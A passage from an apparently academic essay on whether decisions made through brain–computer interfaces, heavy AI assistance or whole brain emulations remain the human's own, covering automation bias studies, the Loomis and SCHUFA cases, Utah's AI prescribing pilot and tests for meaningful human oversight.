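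That is reassuring about spellers of this kind. In 4.4% of selections, however, the prior led the system to choose the right letter when the brain signal alone would have missed it. This figure excludes any selections in which the prior overrode a correct signal.

The balance can be much worse when a language model rewrites whole messages. A second summary, Yesil Science's *AI changes the meaning of brain signals* (2026), reports that the same group gave 20 language models text with simulated typing errors and asked them to restore it. The models changed the meaning of 2.2% of messages when the text had no errors and 60.3% when 40% of the characters were wrong. Of the outputs the models gave at least 90% confidence, 28.4% were unfaithful to the original. Cautious editing and leaving doubtful text alone both helped, but even the best policy changed the meaning of 18% of messages. A device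 as accurate as the one in Card and colleagues' study would rarely produce text with so many errors, but a scalp device with a tired user might.

It would be a mistake to use the contribution fraction as a legal test and treat a decision as the user's if the brain supplied, say, 90% of it. One reason is that the fraction is an average. Suppose two officials each write a 500-character decision with a neural share of 0.914. The prior only corrected the spelling of "eligibility" in the first official's decision, but it changed "now eligible" to "not eligible" in the second's. The second official therefore did not make the decision that claimants received.

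A low share can also be harmless. If the user in the letter example sees "jobs" on the screen, deletes it and spells "Joan", the final text is the user's own, however much the software contributed. Picking a whole phrase from a list takes very little brain signal, yet it can be as deliberate as ticking a box on a form. Van Stuijvenberg and colleagues report the view that the most pressing ethical question is whether the user sufficiently endorses the output. They add that users may accept a phrase that is only close to what they meant, and may even come to believe they meant it. Endorsement is therefore good evidence of authorship only when rejecting the output is as easy as accepting it.

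### Keeping consent inside the brain

Another approach is to specify where certain steps must happen. Kitamura (2025), in *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, compares ways of raising human intelligence to keep up with AI. For this comparison, Kitamura assumes that any processing that directly determines whether consent is valid must happen in the user's brain.

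If that is right, a more powerful computer can increase a person's capacity to consent only up to a limit. The computer can gather and summarise information, but the brain can take in only so much of what the computer sends. Kitamura thinks that extra brain tissue grown from stem cells would raise the limit, because it would process information as part of the brain.

The proposal offers drafters the useful idea that a device may do much of the work as long as the user understands what is at stake, makes the choice and confirms it. But Kitamura assumes the requirement without arguing for it, and it gives odd results if taken literally. The man who had half his brain replaced by prostheses would lose some of his capacity to consent, even if he reasoned exactly as before. A rule that requires the user to carry out the key steps would be better than one that specifies which tissue must do so.

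Tracing an output to the user's brain is not enough to show that the user made a decision. A reactive BCI can act before its user has decided anything, even if its output comes entirely from the user's brain activity.

### Koecke on weapons that fire before awareness

Koecke compares two ways a soldier could use a BCI to control an unmanned vehicle carrying a machine gun. With an active BCI, the soldier looks through the vehicle's camera, identifies a target, and fires by imagining a button press. With a reactive BCI, a computer shows the soldier a new image of the surroundings every 200 to 500 milliseconds. The soldier's brain responds to a target before the soldier is aware of having seen it, and the computer treats that response as an order to fire. The soldier can switch the system off at any time but cannot stop a particular shot.

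Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to review new weapons and means of warfare. The gun cannot fire without the soldier's brain, so Koecke reviews soldier and machine together. The combination is lawful only if it allows the soldier to distinguish combatants from civilians and to avoid civilian harm that is excessive relative to the expected military advantage.

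The active BCI passes because the soldier can hesitate and look again. Koecke illustrates why this matters with an example from Noel Sharkey. A man without a uniform fires a rifle near a platoon. He looks like an attacker, but he has just shot a wolf that took one of his goats. A soldier who pauses may realise this. With a reactive BCI, the man could be killed as soon as the soldier glimpses the rifle.

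Koecke judges the reactive BCI by meaningful human control, the standard from the debate on autonomous weapons that human involvement must be able to shape the outcome. The phrase isn't in the protocol, but Koecke uses it as shorthand for whether the soldier can predictably keep the weapon within the law.

A defender of reactive BCIs could argue that testing is enough to ensure this. The soldier would react to simulated scenes and then judge the same scenes consciously. If the two sets of answers nearly always agreed, commanders could predict that the soldier's reactions would be lawful. Results so far are not encouraging. Koecke cites a 2017 study in which participants had to respond to people carrying guns and spare people without them. Median error rates were between 5% and 12%.

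Koecke would reject the argument even if the error rates fell. Armed forces owe civilians constant care throughout an operation and must take every feasible precaution. With a reactive BCI, letting the same soldier decide consciously is always an obvious precaution. The soldier's reactions will at best be as accurate as their considered judgement. Supporters of fully autonomous weapons, by contrast, can at least claim that the machine might do better than a person.

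The reason to skip that precaution would be speed. Koecke replies that a ban would slow both sides equally, and that an army cannot justify a reactive BCI by the pace of fighting that such weapons created. This argument is convincing if both sides obey the ban, but less so if one side cheats or if only a reactive system could respond in time to an incoming missile.

Koecke therefore adopts the supervision standard, which most scholars in the debate on autonomous weapons support. Under this standard, the soldier need not start each attack consciously but must be able to oversee it and intervene. Koecke applies the standard using a model by Kwik, in which the soldier must understand the system, choose when to use it, and keep control while it operates. Training can teach the soldier which situations trigger false reactions, and the soldier can decline to use the system in those situations.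 But control during operation includes the power to call off an attack, which a reactive BCI does not allow because the signal that fires the gun comes before awareness. Koecke concludes that reactive control of weapons is unlawful from the outset.

Koecke acknowledges that the division between active and reactive BCIs is somewhat simplified, and that other lawyers might apply the duty of care only to particular attacks. Under that reading, states could develop reactive BCIs but would have to use them carefully.

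The simplification matters outside warfare. A P300 speller is technically reactive, because it detects the brain's response to a flashing letter. But its user has already chosen the letter and is waiting for it to flash, so the choice comes before the signal. In Koecke's weapon, the signal comes first and no conscious choice has to follow. An assessor should therefore check whether the choice came before the signal, rather than rely on the manufacturer's label.

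The lack of a veto is also partly a design choice. An engineer could make any reactive BCI hold its command for a few seconds so that the user could cancel it. On the battlefield this delay would remove the speed that made the device attractive, but in a benefits office it would not matter.

### Checks for an assessor

A decision made through a brain–computer interface should at least require a deliberate command. The assessor can ask what the user has to do to issue a decision, and whether the user could do it by accident. In a simple trial, the official using the device reads files, listens to a colleague arguing for approval, and tries not to decide anything. Any approval the device records is false. The assessor can also feed the device random noise in place of brain signals. A benefits device fails this test if it writes "approved". *What Are We Actually Decoding?* (2026) describes this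 kind of test for decoders that read language from outside the skull. If a decoder still beats chance on noise of the same length, it is relying on something other than brain activity.

Users should confirm a decision through a different channel from the original command. Sankaran and colleagues recommend a separate, highly reliable signal, such as an attempted hand movement or a glance, for endorsing messages when the stakes are high. Suppose the BCI misreads 4% of choices and an eye tracker independently misreads 4% of confirmations. Both errors would occur together in fewer than 2 of every 1,000 cases. The benefit largely disappears if the same AI copilot assists with both steps, because it will bias both toward the same choice.

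Small details of the screen can affect the decision. The system in Card and colleagues' study pulls the user's gaze cursor slightly towards the centre of nearby buttons, which makes them easier to select. This is harmless if every button attracts the cursor equally, but not if "confirm" attracts it more strongly than "cancel". The confirmation should also state the decision in full, such as "Stop payment to this claimant", because "OK" doesn't show what the user is confirming.

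To veto a decision, the official needs enough time and a channel that works when the BCI doesn't. The agency could hold every decision for an hour before it takes effect and let the official cancel it with an eye movement or through a carer. The assessor should test this by having the official cancel some decisions at random. The official should also receive a list of the day's decisions, because a veto gives no protection if they never learn what the system has recorded.

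Logs let someone else check all this later. They should contain the decoder's original estimates, the language model's prior and its weight, the output before and after correction, and the cursor's path with and without the copilot. Zhang and Liu's results support keeping these records separate. In their tests, a system with separate access to the brain-signal scores and the prior's scores answered 74.5% of the time, compared with 56.7% for one that used only the final confidence. The two were about equally reliable when they answered.

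With separate records, an assessor can replay a decision as Gorenshtein and colleagues did, by removing or replacing the language model. If the outcome stays the same, the software did not determine it. If the outcome changes, the assessor should look for a valid confirmation, because the user may still have read and accepted the result.

Detailed logs of brain signals also put privacy at risk. The man in the home study could switch on a privacy mode that stopped the system from saving anything, and an official needs the same protection for private conversations. A rule could require logging only from when the official opens a file until the decision takes effect, and limit access to people reviewing that decision.

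In the benefits official's case, these checks would separate the good approvals from the doubtful ones without removing anyone from their job. An approval stands if the cursor would have reached "approve" without help, or if the copilot finished the move and the official then confirmed it through another channel. If the copilot finished the move and the official did not confirm it, the agency should treat the file as undecided and ask the official to decide it again.

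## Judging decisions made with heavy AI assistance

Most people who decide with the help of AI have no implant. They read a recommendation on a screen and then decide. Nobody doubts that they are human, but in one way it is harder to judge how much of the decision is their own than it was for BCI users. A device can log how far its copilot moved the cursor, but there is no log of how much a recommendation influenced the person who read it.

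Suppose a reviewer in a benefits agency has an AI assistant that reads every file before she does, recommends whether to stop the payment, and drafts the reasons. She agrees with nearly all of its recommendations. She can explain any of her decisions fluently, though the explanation usually comes from the assistant.

### Could the assistant be part of the reviewer?

If the assistant were part of the reviewer's mind, there would be no outside influence to worry about. The best-known argument for a view like this is *The Extended Mind* (1998), by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers. In their example, Inga hears about an exhibition, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and sets off. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in the notebook where he keeps the facts he needs, and sets off too. Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled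 it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her. They argue that if we would call a process thinking when it happens inside the head, we should call it thinking when it happens outside.

Clark and Chalmers did not want this to cover every book in the library, so they set conditions, which Otto meets. He always has the notebook and rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant. He can find the information easily, and he trusts it automatically. He also consciously accepted each entry in the past, which is why it is there, though Clark and Chalmers were less sure that this last condition was necessary.

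An office assistant that is always open meets the conditions of constant use and easy access, but it fits the condition of past acceptance poorly, because the reviewer cannot have accepted a recommendation about a file she has never seen. Her defender could drop that condition, or argue that she accepted the assistant as a whole when she learned to trust it. Even so, the assistant gives her new conclusions, unlike Otto's notebook, which records conclusions he had already reached.

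Automatic trust is a bigger problem for the defence. It makes the assistant more like part of her mind, but it is also close to what Article 14 of the EU AI Act calls automation bias, which overseers are supposed to guard against. Checking each recommendation against the file would mean treating the assistant as an outside source, but without those checks she isn't doing the review that the rule requires.

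The usual reply to the extended-mind argument is that the assistant is an adviser, because it is trained, owned and updated separately from the reviewer. Suppose an overnight update reverses its recommendations in 40 of 1,000 pending files. If the assistant were part of the reviewer, part of her mind would have reached the opposite conclusion about 40 people while she slept, without any new fact or argument. The reply is not decisive, since people's moods also change overnight without a reason, and a company could own the software in a memory implant.

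A stronger objection is that many people use the same assistant. If the assistant counted as part of each of 300 reviewers, they would share part of a mind, and a second reviewer's signature would add less than an independent opinion. Calling the assistant part of each person therefore does not make their judgements independent.

Baum and Laux borrow from this philosophy but do not claim that a person and a machine become a single agent. They call a judgement "hybrid" if the person could not have formed a judgement with the same content without the machine. This definition describes the reviewer's dependence on the machine well enough for someone drafting a rule. However the philosophical dispute is resolved, a rule can treat a system as an adviser if it recommends an outcome and someone other than its user trains or updates it. Such a rule would not cover a memory implant that only helps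 its user recall a file.

### What the courts have looked at

Wisconsin charged Eric Loomis with five offences over a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to two less serious charges. The sentencing judge had a report from COMPAS, a commercial program that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending, which rated Loomis as high risk. The company that made COMPAS kept its method secret, so Loomis could not examine how the program had weighed the facts about him.

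His challenge failed in the Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). According to the opinion's text on FindLaw, the sentencing judge had said that "other independent factors" supported the decision, so the score did not determine it. The ruling lets judges consider such scores, with written warnings about their limits, but not rely on them to decide whether or how long to imprison someone. Christopher Slobogin, a law professor quoted in Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor*, objected that a high score will still make a defendant much less likely to get the minimum sentence, other things being equal.

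Calling a score "not determinative" means that the outcome would have been the same without it. The Wisconsin court inferred this from the judge's own explanation. That is weak evidence, because a judge who has seen a high score may read the rest of the file differently and then sincerely cite that material as the reason for the decision.

In Europe's leading case, the court looked at outcomes instead. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gives lenders scores that predict whether people will repay. A woman known as OQ could not get a loan after SCHUFA supplied information about her, and SCHUFA would not fully explain how it had calculated her score. It argued that it only did preparatory work and that the lender made the decision.

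The Court of Justice of the European Union disagreed in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if a third party "draws strongly" on it to grant or refuse a contract. Verfassungsblog (2023) explains that the dispute was over whether a score could be a decision at all, since nobody contested that the score was automated or that refusing credit was serious enough for Article 22 to apply. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the judges' concern that counting only the bank's act would leave a gap in legal protection.

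The judgment stops a company from avoiding Article 22 merely by having someone else sign the refusal. But a high rate of agreement between the score and the bank's decisions does not prove that the bank's staff depended on the score. If they would have refused the same applicants after reading the files themselves, the score did not change the decisions. Testing for dependence therefore requires finding out what the staff would have decided without the score.

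A similar dispute could arise under the EU AI Act, which exempts some systems that perform only a "preparatory task" from its high-risk duties. Langer and colleagues report that a legal scholar asked how to read this exemption. The exemption does not cover systems that profile individuals, so a credit-scoring system would not qualify, but a tool that summarises files might. After the SCHUFA ruling, a supplier would be unwise to rely on the "preparatory" label if officials almost always follow the summary.

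Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision made without "meaningful human involvement" counts as automated. The act allows most automated decisions that significantly affect people, as long as those people can learn about the decision, respond to it, obtain human intervention and contest it. It sets stricter limits on decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. An agency that wrongly classes its reviewers' involvement as meaningful may therefore deny claimants these safeguards.

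The test is better than asking whether a human was present, but it does not specify how much influence is enough. The reviewer reads files, presses the button and could refuse, so her lawyer would call her role meaningful. A claimant's lawyer would point out that she departs from the assistant's advice in only 3% of cases.

### What a person's answer can change

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, by Chiodo and colleagues, tries to make differences like these precise. It models the AI system as an oracle machine, a program that can pause, ask an outside source a question, and continue with the answer. Here the outside source is a person. A question is real only if different answers could lead to different sets of possible results, and the power to stop the process does not count towards this.

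This gives three main arrangements. In trivial monitoring, the system asks no real questions, so the person can only let it finish or halt it. An example is a route planner that offers a driver one route to accept or reject. In endpoint action, the system asks one real question at the end, and the answer is the result, as when the planner offers three routes and the driver chooses one. In involved interaction, the system asks several real questions, with no limit fixed in advance, and computes between them. The driver and planner might work out the destination, stops and timing together in this way.

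Chiodo and colleagues read Article 22 as generally ruling out trivial monitoring for significant decisions, but as currently satisfied by an endpoint action. They would prefer the law to encourage involved interaction, because each question reveals something about what the system is doing. But involved interaction also makes responsibility harder to trace, because after thirty exchanges nobody may be able to tell which one caused the mistake.

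More questions do not always mean more influence, however. Twenty yes-or-no questions can be equivalent to one choice from 1,048,576 options, although only the questions are practical for a person to answer. Chiodo and colleagues acknowledge that many small exchanges may also leave the result almost unchanged. They argue that bank staff in SCHUFA's case had a real choice at the end, but that in practice their role had slipped back into trivial monitoring. Their categories therefore show the most influence a person could have, without measuring how much of it the person uses.

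A low limit makes it unfair to blame the person. In 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed a pedestrian. The system detected her 5.6 seconds before the collision but repeatedly misclassified her, and it didn't warn the driver until 0.2 seconds before impact. The driver had been looking down and took the wheel with 0.02 seconds left. Chiodo and colleagues note that legal liability fell on the driver, not the company. The driver's inattention was a serious failure, but no one could have made a considered decision in the 0.2 seconds after the warning.

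### The Utah prescribing pilot

In October 2026, Utah began a one-year pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues initial prescriptions for mild to moderate acne. Patients scan their faces with an app and answer questions about their health. The company refers severe or complex cases to a doctor, according to *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026).

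Physicians reduce their oversight in three stages, according to the company's account in ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026). For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently review and approve every prescription before the patient receives it. In the second stage, which covers up to 500 patients, the system prescribes directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. After that, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, along with every case that involves a side effect or an escalation. The first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight.

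During the first stage, each physician is a gate in Baum and Laux's sense, because no prescription goes out without a physician's approval. But if physicians can only approve or reject what the system wrote, Chiodo and colleagues would call this trivial monitoring. Both descriptions are accurate, because the physicians control whether the patient gets the proposed treatment but not which treatment the system proposes. That is enough for a rule meant to restrain a risky system, but not for one meant to ensure that a doctor chooses the treatment. If the physicians can also change the prescription, the decision is much closer to an ordinary medical one.

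The prescription stops being the physicians' decision when the second stage begins, even though they still review every case. By the time they review it, the patient may have been using the cream for a week. A physician can tell the patient to stop, but that is a new decision. Baum and Laux call this kind of involvement asynchronous, because the review can improve how the system handles later patients but cannot change a decision the system has already made.

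In the final stage, most patients' prescriptions will never reach a physician. Suppose the system writes 1,000 prescriptions in a month and a physician would have objected to 50 of them. A random sample of 100 would contain about 5 of those, and a physician would see the other 45 only if they led to a side effect or an escalation. People still shape these decisions by limiting the system to certain treatments and setting the rules for referral, but they are deciding a policy rather than each prescription.

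Before each move to the next stage, the company must show 95% agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events, and the state must approve in writing. The agreement and safety requirements are sensible, but meeting them doesn't prove much. If physicians see the system's prescription before forming their own view, some of their agreement may be deference. Agreement would be better evidence if they wrote their own prescription first. Even if none of 500 patients had a serious event, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 170, at the usual 95% confidence level.

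Utah is at least open about letting an AI system make prescribing decisions without a doctor. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes the company fully responsible for monitoring the system and bars it from using its terms of service to exclude liability for harm that the system's outputs cause. A harmed patient can therefore sue the company, although no doctor made the choice. If the state had instead required a doctor to sign every prescription but allowed ten seconds for each, there would have been more human involvement on paper, but patients might have been no safer.

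An earlier Utah pilot, run by Doctronic, lets AI renew existing prescriptions. Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania whom Sunil quotes, said this amounted to giving a medical licence to "something that is not human". When the state's medical board urged Utah to suspend the pilot, the Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that it was still in its first phase, in which a licensed physician reviewed every refill. That reply applies only during the first phase, and even then its strength depends on how carefully the physicians review the refills.

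### How far people defer

Several recent experiments have measured what people do when AI advice is wrong. *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), by Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington, asked 528 people to choose between job applicants for 16 occupations. The researchers simulated AI recommendations with different degrees of racial bias. Participants who had no advice, or unbiased advice, chose applicants of different races at equal rates. When the advice strongly favoured one group, they followed it up to 90% of the time. The comparison with people who had no advice shows that the AI changed participants' choices and did not merely match them.

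Training does not seem to solve the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), by Qazi and colleagues, reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. All diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put errors into the advice on three cases. Those physicians scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the others. The trial was small and used written cases rather than real patients.

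Experience helps somewhat in resisting wrong AI suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience classified about 80% of mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 20% for inexperienced radiologists and 46% for the most experienced.

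*Experts Warn of Humans Becoming Empty Vessels Controlled by AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that experts already see signs of "cognitive surrender", in which people let an AI tool replace their own thinking. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) tested this in three experiments with 1,372 people. Participants solved puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer, and could consult an AI assistant whose accuracy the researchers secretly varied. Compared with working without AI, participants' accuracy in the first experiment was 25 percentage points higher when the assistant was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Using the assistant also made people more confident, even when it had misled them. Paying for correct answers and giving immediate feedback did not remove the pattern.

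A benefits reviewer has more time and more at stake than someone solving puzzles online, so these percentages may not apply to her. They still show that neither her confidence nor her training certificate is good evidence that she would catch a mistake.

### Learning or deference?

The agency can start by finding out how often the advice changes the reviewer's decisions. Suppose she would disagree with the AI on 200 of 1,000 files if she decided alone, but disagrees on only 30 when she sees its advice. If those 30 are among the 200, the advice changed 170 of her decisions, or 85% of the 200. If some of the 30 are new disagreements, it changed more than 170.

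The agency cannot observe her deciding the same file both with and without the AI's advice, but it can hide the advice on 100 randomly chosen files. She would disagree with the AI on about 20 of them. With a sample that small, her true rate of disagreement without the advice could easily be between 12% and 28%, so the advice could have removed between about 75% and 89% of her disagreements.

A figure of 85% may mean that she is learning from the assistant. It may have flagged a payslip she overlooked, and she rightly changes her mind once she sees it, as she would if a good colleague had pointed it out. She may equally be giving way because disagreeing takes longer. The table shows two reviewers who each followed the AI on 170 of the 200 disputed files. The only options are to continue or stop the payment, and the AI is right on 170 of the files.

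| Disputed files | Reviewer who learns | Reviewer who defers |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, reviewer follows it | 170 | 145 |
| AI right, reviewer rejects it | 0 | 25 |
| AI wrong, reviewer follows it | 0 | 25 |
| AI wrong, reviewer rejects it | 30 | 5 |
| Total followed | 170 | 170 |
| Wrong decisions | 0 | 50 |

The learner is unrealistically perfect, but the contrast is clear. The person who defers follows the AI about equally often whether it is right or wrong, so her review hardly separates good advice from bad. Her 50 errors are far fewer than the 170 she would have made alone, but more than the 30 the AI would have made without her. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), by Vaccaro and colleagues, found a similar pattern across 106 experiments, in which people and AI together did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone.

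Deferring can therefore be reasonable. If the reviewer knew that the AI was right in 170 of every 200 disputes, she would make the fewest errors by following it every time. An agency that cares only about accuracy might accept that, and then question whether it needs her. If the purpose of her review is to provide an independent check on the AI, she provides hardly any by always deferring.

Usually nobody knows the right answer for every file, so the agency cannot fill in the table from ordinary work alone. It can instead plant errors. It takes 60 old files with known answers that reviewers normally get right unaided, attaches wrong advice to each, and mixes them into the ordinary work. The learner should reject nearly all of the wrong advice. The reviewer who defers would reject it in about 10 of the 60 files, since she rejected 5 out of 30 in the table.

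The agency should also include difficult files with correct advice, or a reviewer could pass by rejecting everything. The planted errors should resemble the system's real mistakes, because anyone can spot a recommendation about the wrong person. Reviewers should know that the agency plants errors but not where or how often, since frequent errors would make them unusually alert. The agency must intercept decisions on these test files before they affect a real payment.

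### Testing whether a rule has been met

Regulators will be tempted to use checklists, which take less work than experiments. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) contrast the two approaches. A checklist might confirm that the overseer has had training, knows about automation bias and has a stop button. An experiment measures whether overseers notice bad outputs and override them correctly while monitoring the system for a set time. The physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial would have satisfied the training item on the checklist.

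Experiments are expensive, and results from one office may not hold in another or after a software update. Some errors also have no agreed definition. People can measure unfairness, for example, in several incompatible ways. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, for example by running an experiment when the checklist gives an unclear result. That saves money, but a checklist can give a clear result that is wrong. For decisions that can take away someone's income or freedom, an agency should plant some errors even when every item on the checklist is met.

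No study supplies a pass mark, but an agency could set one by comparing assisted reviewers with unaided colleagues on the same planted files. If the colleagues reject 54 of the 60 wrong recommendations and the assisted reviewers reject 10, the assisted reviewers are reviewing in name only in most of the cases where review matters. The test cannot show which of a reviewer's past decisions were her own, so a claimant who contests a past decision should get a new one from someone who has not seen the AI's advice.

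The comparison with unaided work becomes less reliable over time, because long use of AI can change how people decide without it. Baum and Laux describe an intensive-care doctor who has used a warning system for so long that its way of assessing risk influences even the decision to override it. Skills can also decline. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the introduction, and in 22.4% of those done without AI afterwards. The study was observational, so other factors may have contributed to the fall.

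In the benefits agency, this could hide a decline in the quality of review by making the figures look better. After five years with the assistant, the reviewer might differ from it on only 60 files when working alone, and on 30 when she sees its advice. The advice would then appear to change half of her independent decisions instead of 85%, even though she had become less independent. To detect this, the agency should keep a set of files that experienced reviewers decided before the assistant arrived, and test its current staff on them every year without advice.

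## Judging decisions by whole brain emulations

The benefits agency can test how much its reviewer depends on an AI assistant by having her work without it. It could not run the same test on the retired official's emulation that applied for a post there, because the emulation would be a program and could not work without a computer. An assessor would need to know whether the emulation is the same person as the retired official, whether it is an accurate copy, whether the people who run its computer control its decisions, and how many deciders a set of copies counts as.

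### What researchers have emulated so far

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) calls a model an emulation only if it goes through the same internal steps as the brain, at some chosen level of detail. A language model trained on somebody's diary, like the AI trained on an official's letters, is only a simulation. If someone asked it about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it would most likely make up a memory. An emulation would either remember the event or report that it could not.

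To make an emulation, researchers would first record the activity of the living brain. After death they would preserve the brain, cut it into very thin slices, and image the slices to map which neurons connect to which. They would then build a computer model that follows the map and adjust it until its activity matched the recordings. The table shows how far this work has gone.

| Animal | Neurons in the brain or nervous system | Wiring imaged in fine detail | What models can do |
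|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 302 | All of it, in about ten individuals | Reproduce some basic behaviours |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 | The whole brain, in both sexes | Predict how neurons respond during feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | About 70 million | About 0.2% of the brain | Imitate parts of the cortex |
| Human | About 86 billion | About 0.00007% of the brain | Run at full size, with estimated wiring |

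Zanichelli and colleagues scored existing models on ten features, and none did well on all of them. The full-size human model in the last row, by Lu and colleagues, has 86 billion simulated neurons. Its builders estimated the connections from brain scans that cannot show individual neurons, so it doesn't reproduce any particular person's wiring. It ran between 65 and 119 times slower than a real brain. At that speed, a file that takes an official a week to decide would take the model more than a year.

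A real human emulation would need far more data. Imaging one human brain within ten years would take about 30,000 electron microscopes, and storing the images would take at least 2 billion terabytes. Tracing a neuron cost about $16,500 in the first roundworm map and costs roughly $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. Even at $100 per neuron, tracing a whole human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are harder to trace.

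Recording neurons' activity may remain an obstacle for longer than mapping them. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that nobody will ever record every neuron in a living human brain. If they are right, builders would have to infer how each neuron behaves from its structure, which researchers cannot yet do reliably. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts human emulation a few decades away. AI has already cut the cost of tracing neurons and could shorten that wait.

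Some recent announcements make emulation look closer than it is. In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems announced that it had connected an emulation of a whole fruit fly brain, with more than 125,000 neurons, to a virtual body, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. The virtual fly walked, groomed itself and found food. The Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes research on brain emulation, replied in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* that the walking and grooming were ready-made routines in the body's software, which the brain model only switched on.

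The phrase "digital twin" can be similarly misleading. The digital twin of the human brain that Stanford University announced in November will be an AI model trained on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). IFLScience's *How Close Are Scientists To Creating "Digital Twins" Of Human Brains?* (2026) uses the same phrase for a copy of one particular brain that can still learn and respond as the original would. A drafter who admits "digital twins" could therefore admit a model that isn't a copy of any particular person's brain.

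### Is it the person?

Suppose engineers eventually make an accurate emulation of the retired official. Whether the emulation is the official depends on what makes someone the same person over time. On the psychological-continuity view, a person survives as long as somebody later has their memories, intentions and character through a chain of overlapping connections, and an accurate emulation could meet that condition. On the biological view, a person is a living organism and ends when that organism dies, so the official died and the emulation is someone or something else.

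The philosopher David Chalmers sets out the best-known arguments on each side. In *Mind Uploading* (2014), he distinguishes three methods: a scan that destroys the brain, a scan that leaves it intact, and gradual replacement of the brain's parts. The case for pessimism starts with the scan that leaves the brain intact. If the official survived the scan, most people would regard the survivor as the official and the emulation as a copy. Destroying the original brain adds nothing to the emulation, so it is hard to see how that could turn the copy into the official.

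The optimistic argument, that a person could survive becoming an emulation, starts with replacing the brain gradually. No single small operation seems to end one person's life and begin another's, so the same person should be there at the end. If the surgeons finished in an hour or a second, the result would be much like destroying the brain and switching on an emulation. Chalmers considers gradual replacement the safer way to survive, but he does not think either argument settles the matter.

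Wiley and Koene (2015), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, argue that the two procedures preserve identity equally well. If they are right, it would be unfair to accept the man with half his brain replaced by prostheses and reject an emulation merely because its change was sudden. Walker (2011), in *Personal Identity and Uploading*, distinguishes token identity from type identity. Two printed copies of a novel are different objects (tokens) but the same book (type). Walker thinks uploading preserves only a person's type identity.

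Philosophers are unlikely to agree soon. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) cites a survey of philosophers about a machine that destroys a traveller's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third thought, or leaned towards thinking, that the traveller survives, and slightly fewer that the traveller dies.

Derek Parfit offered a way to avoid the disagreement. If the scan leaves the official alive, there are two beings with the same memories and plans. They cannot both be the original official, because they are two, but each has nearly everything that makes ordinary survival worth wanting. Parfit concluded that what matters is psychological connectedness or continuity "with the right cause", which he called Relation R, rather than identity.

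Using continuity as the test helps a drafter because continuity comes in degrees and leaves evidence, whereas no test could detect identity itself. The drafter must still decide which causes of continuity count. A brain scan might count, but written records should not, just as they should not count in a test of descent.

Some legal consequences don't depend on identity. The emulation remembers the confidential files that the official read, so it should keep them secret whether or not it is the official. It should also stay out of cases about the official's family. But it should not inherit the official's post automatically, because a living original and several copies could all claim it. A new appointment avoids that dispute and gives the agency a chance to check how good the copy is.

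### Is it accurate?

Comparing an emulation's decisions on old files with the official's is a natural test, but a match can be weak evidence that the emulation reproduces the official's brain. Brunton, Abe and colleagues showed why in *The digital sphinx* (2026) by connecting a model of a roundworm's 302 neurons to a virtual fruit fly. They wired signals from the fly's body to the worm's sensory neurons at random and trained a separate artificial network to turn the worm's output into leg movements. The fly walked very realistically, although worms have no legs. Brunton and colleagues note that a randomly connected network could have replaced the worm's brain, because all the learning took place in the added network.

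An emulated official could have the same fault. If its supplier added a language model to tidy up its reasons, that model might produce most of what the agency saw. An assessor should therefore test the emulation with every such addition switched off.

People are not perfectly consistent, so the assessor needs a baseline. Suppose the official decided 1,000 files twice before the scan, a year apart, and reversed 80 decisions, about half of them against the claimant. If the emulation also departs from the official's first answers on 80 files, it matches those answers as often as the official did. But if 65 of its 80 changes go against the claimant, it has become harsher than the official, which a simple agreement score of 92% would not show. The official has to take these tests before the scan because the scanning methods available today destroy the brain.

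Changes that seldom affect a decision are harder to catch. If an altered attitude affects only 1 file in 500, a test of 300 random files has a 55% chance of containing no such file. Assessors could write cases that test particular values, such as one where a rude claimant has a good claim, or one where a manager gives an instruction that is probably unlawful.

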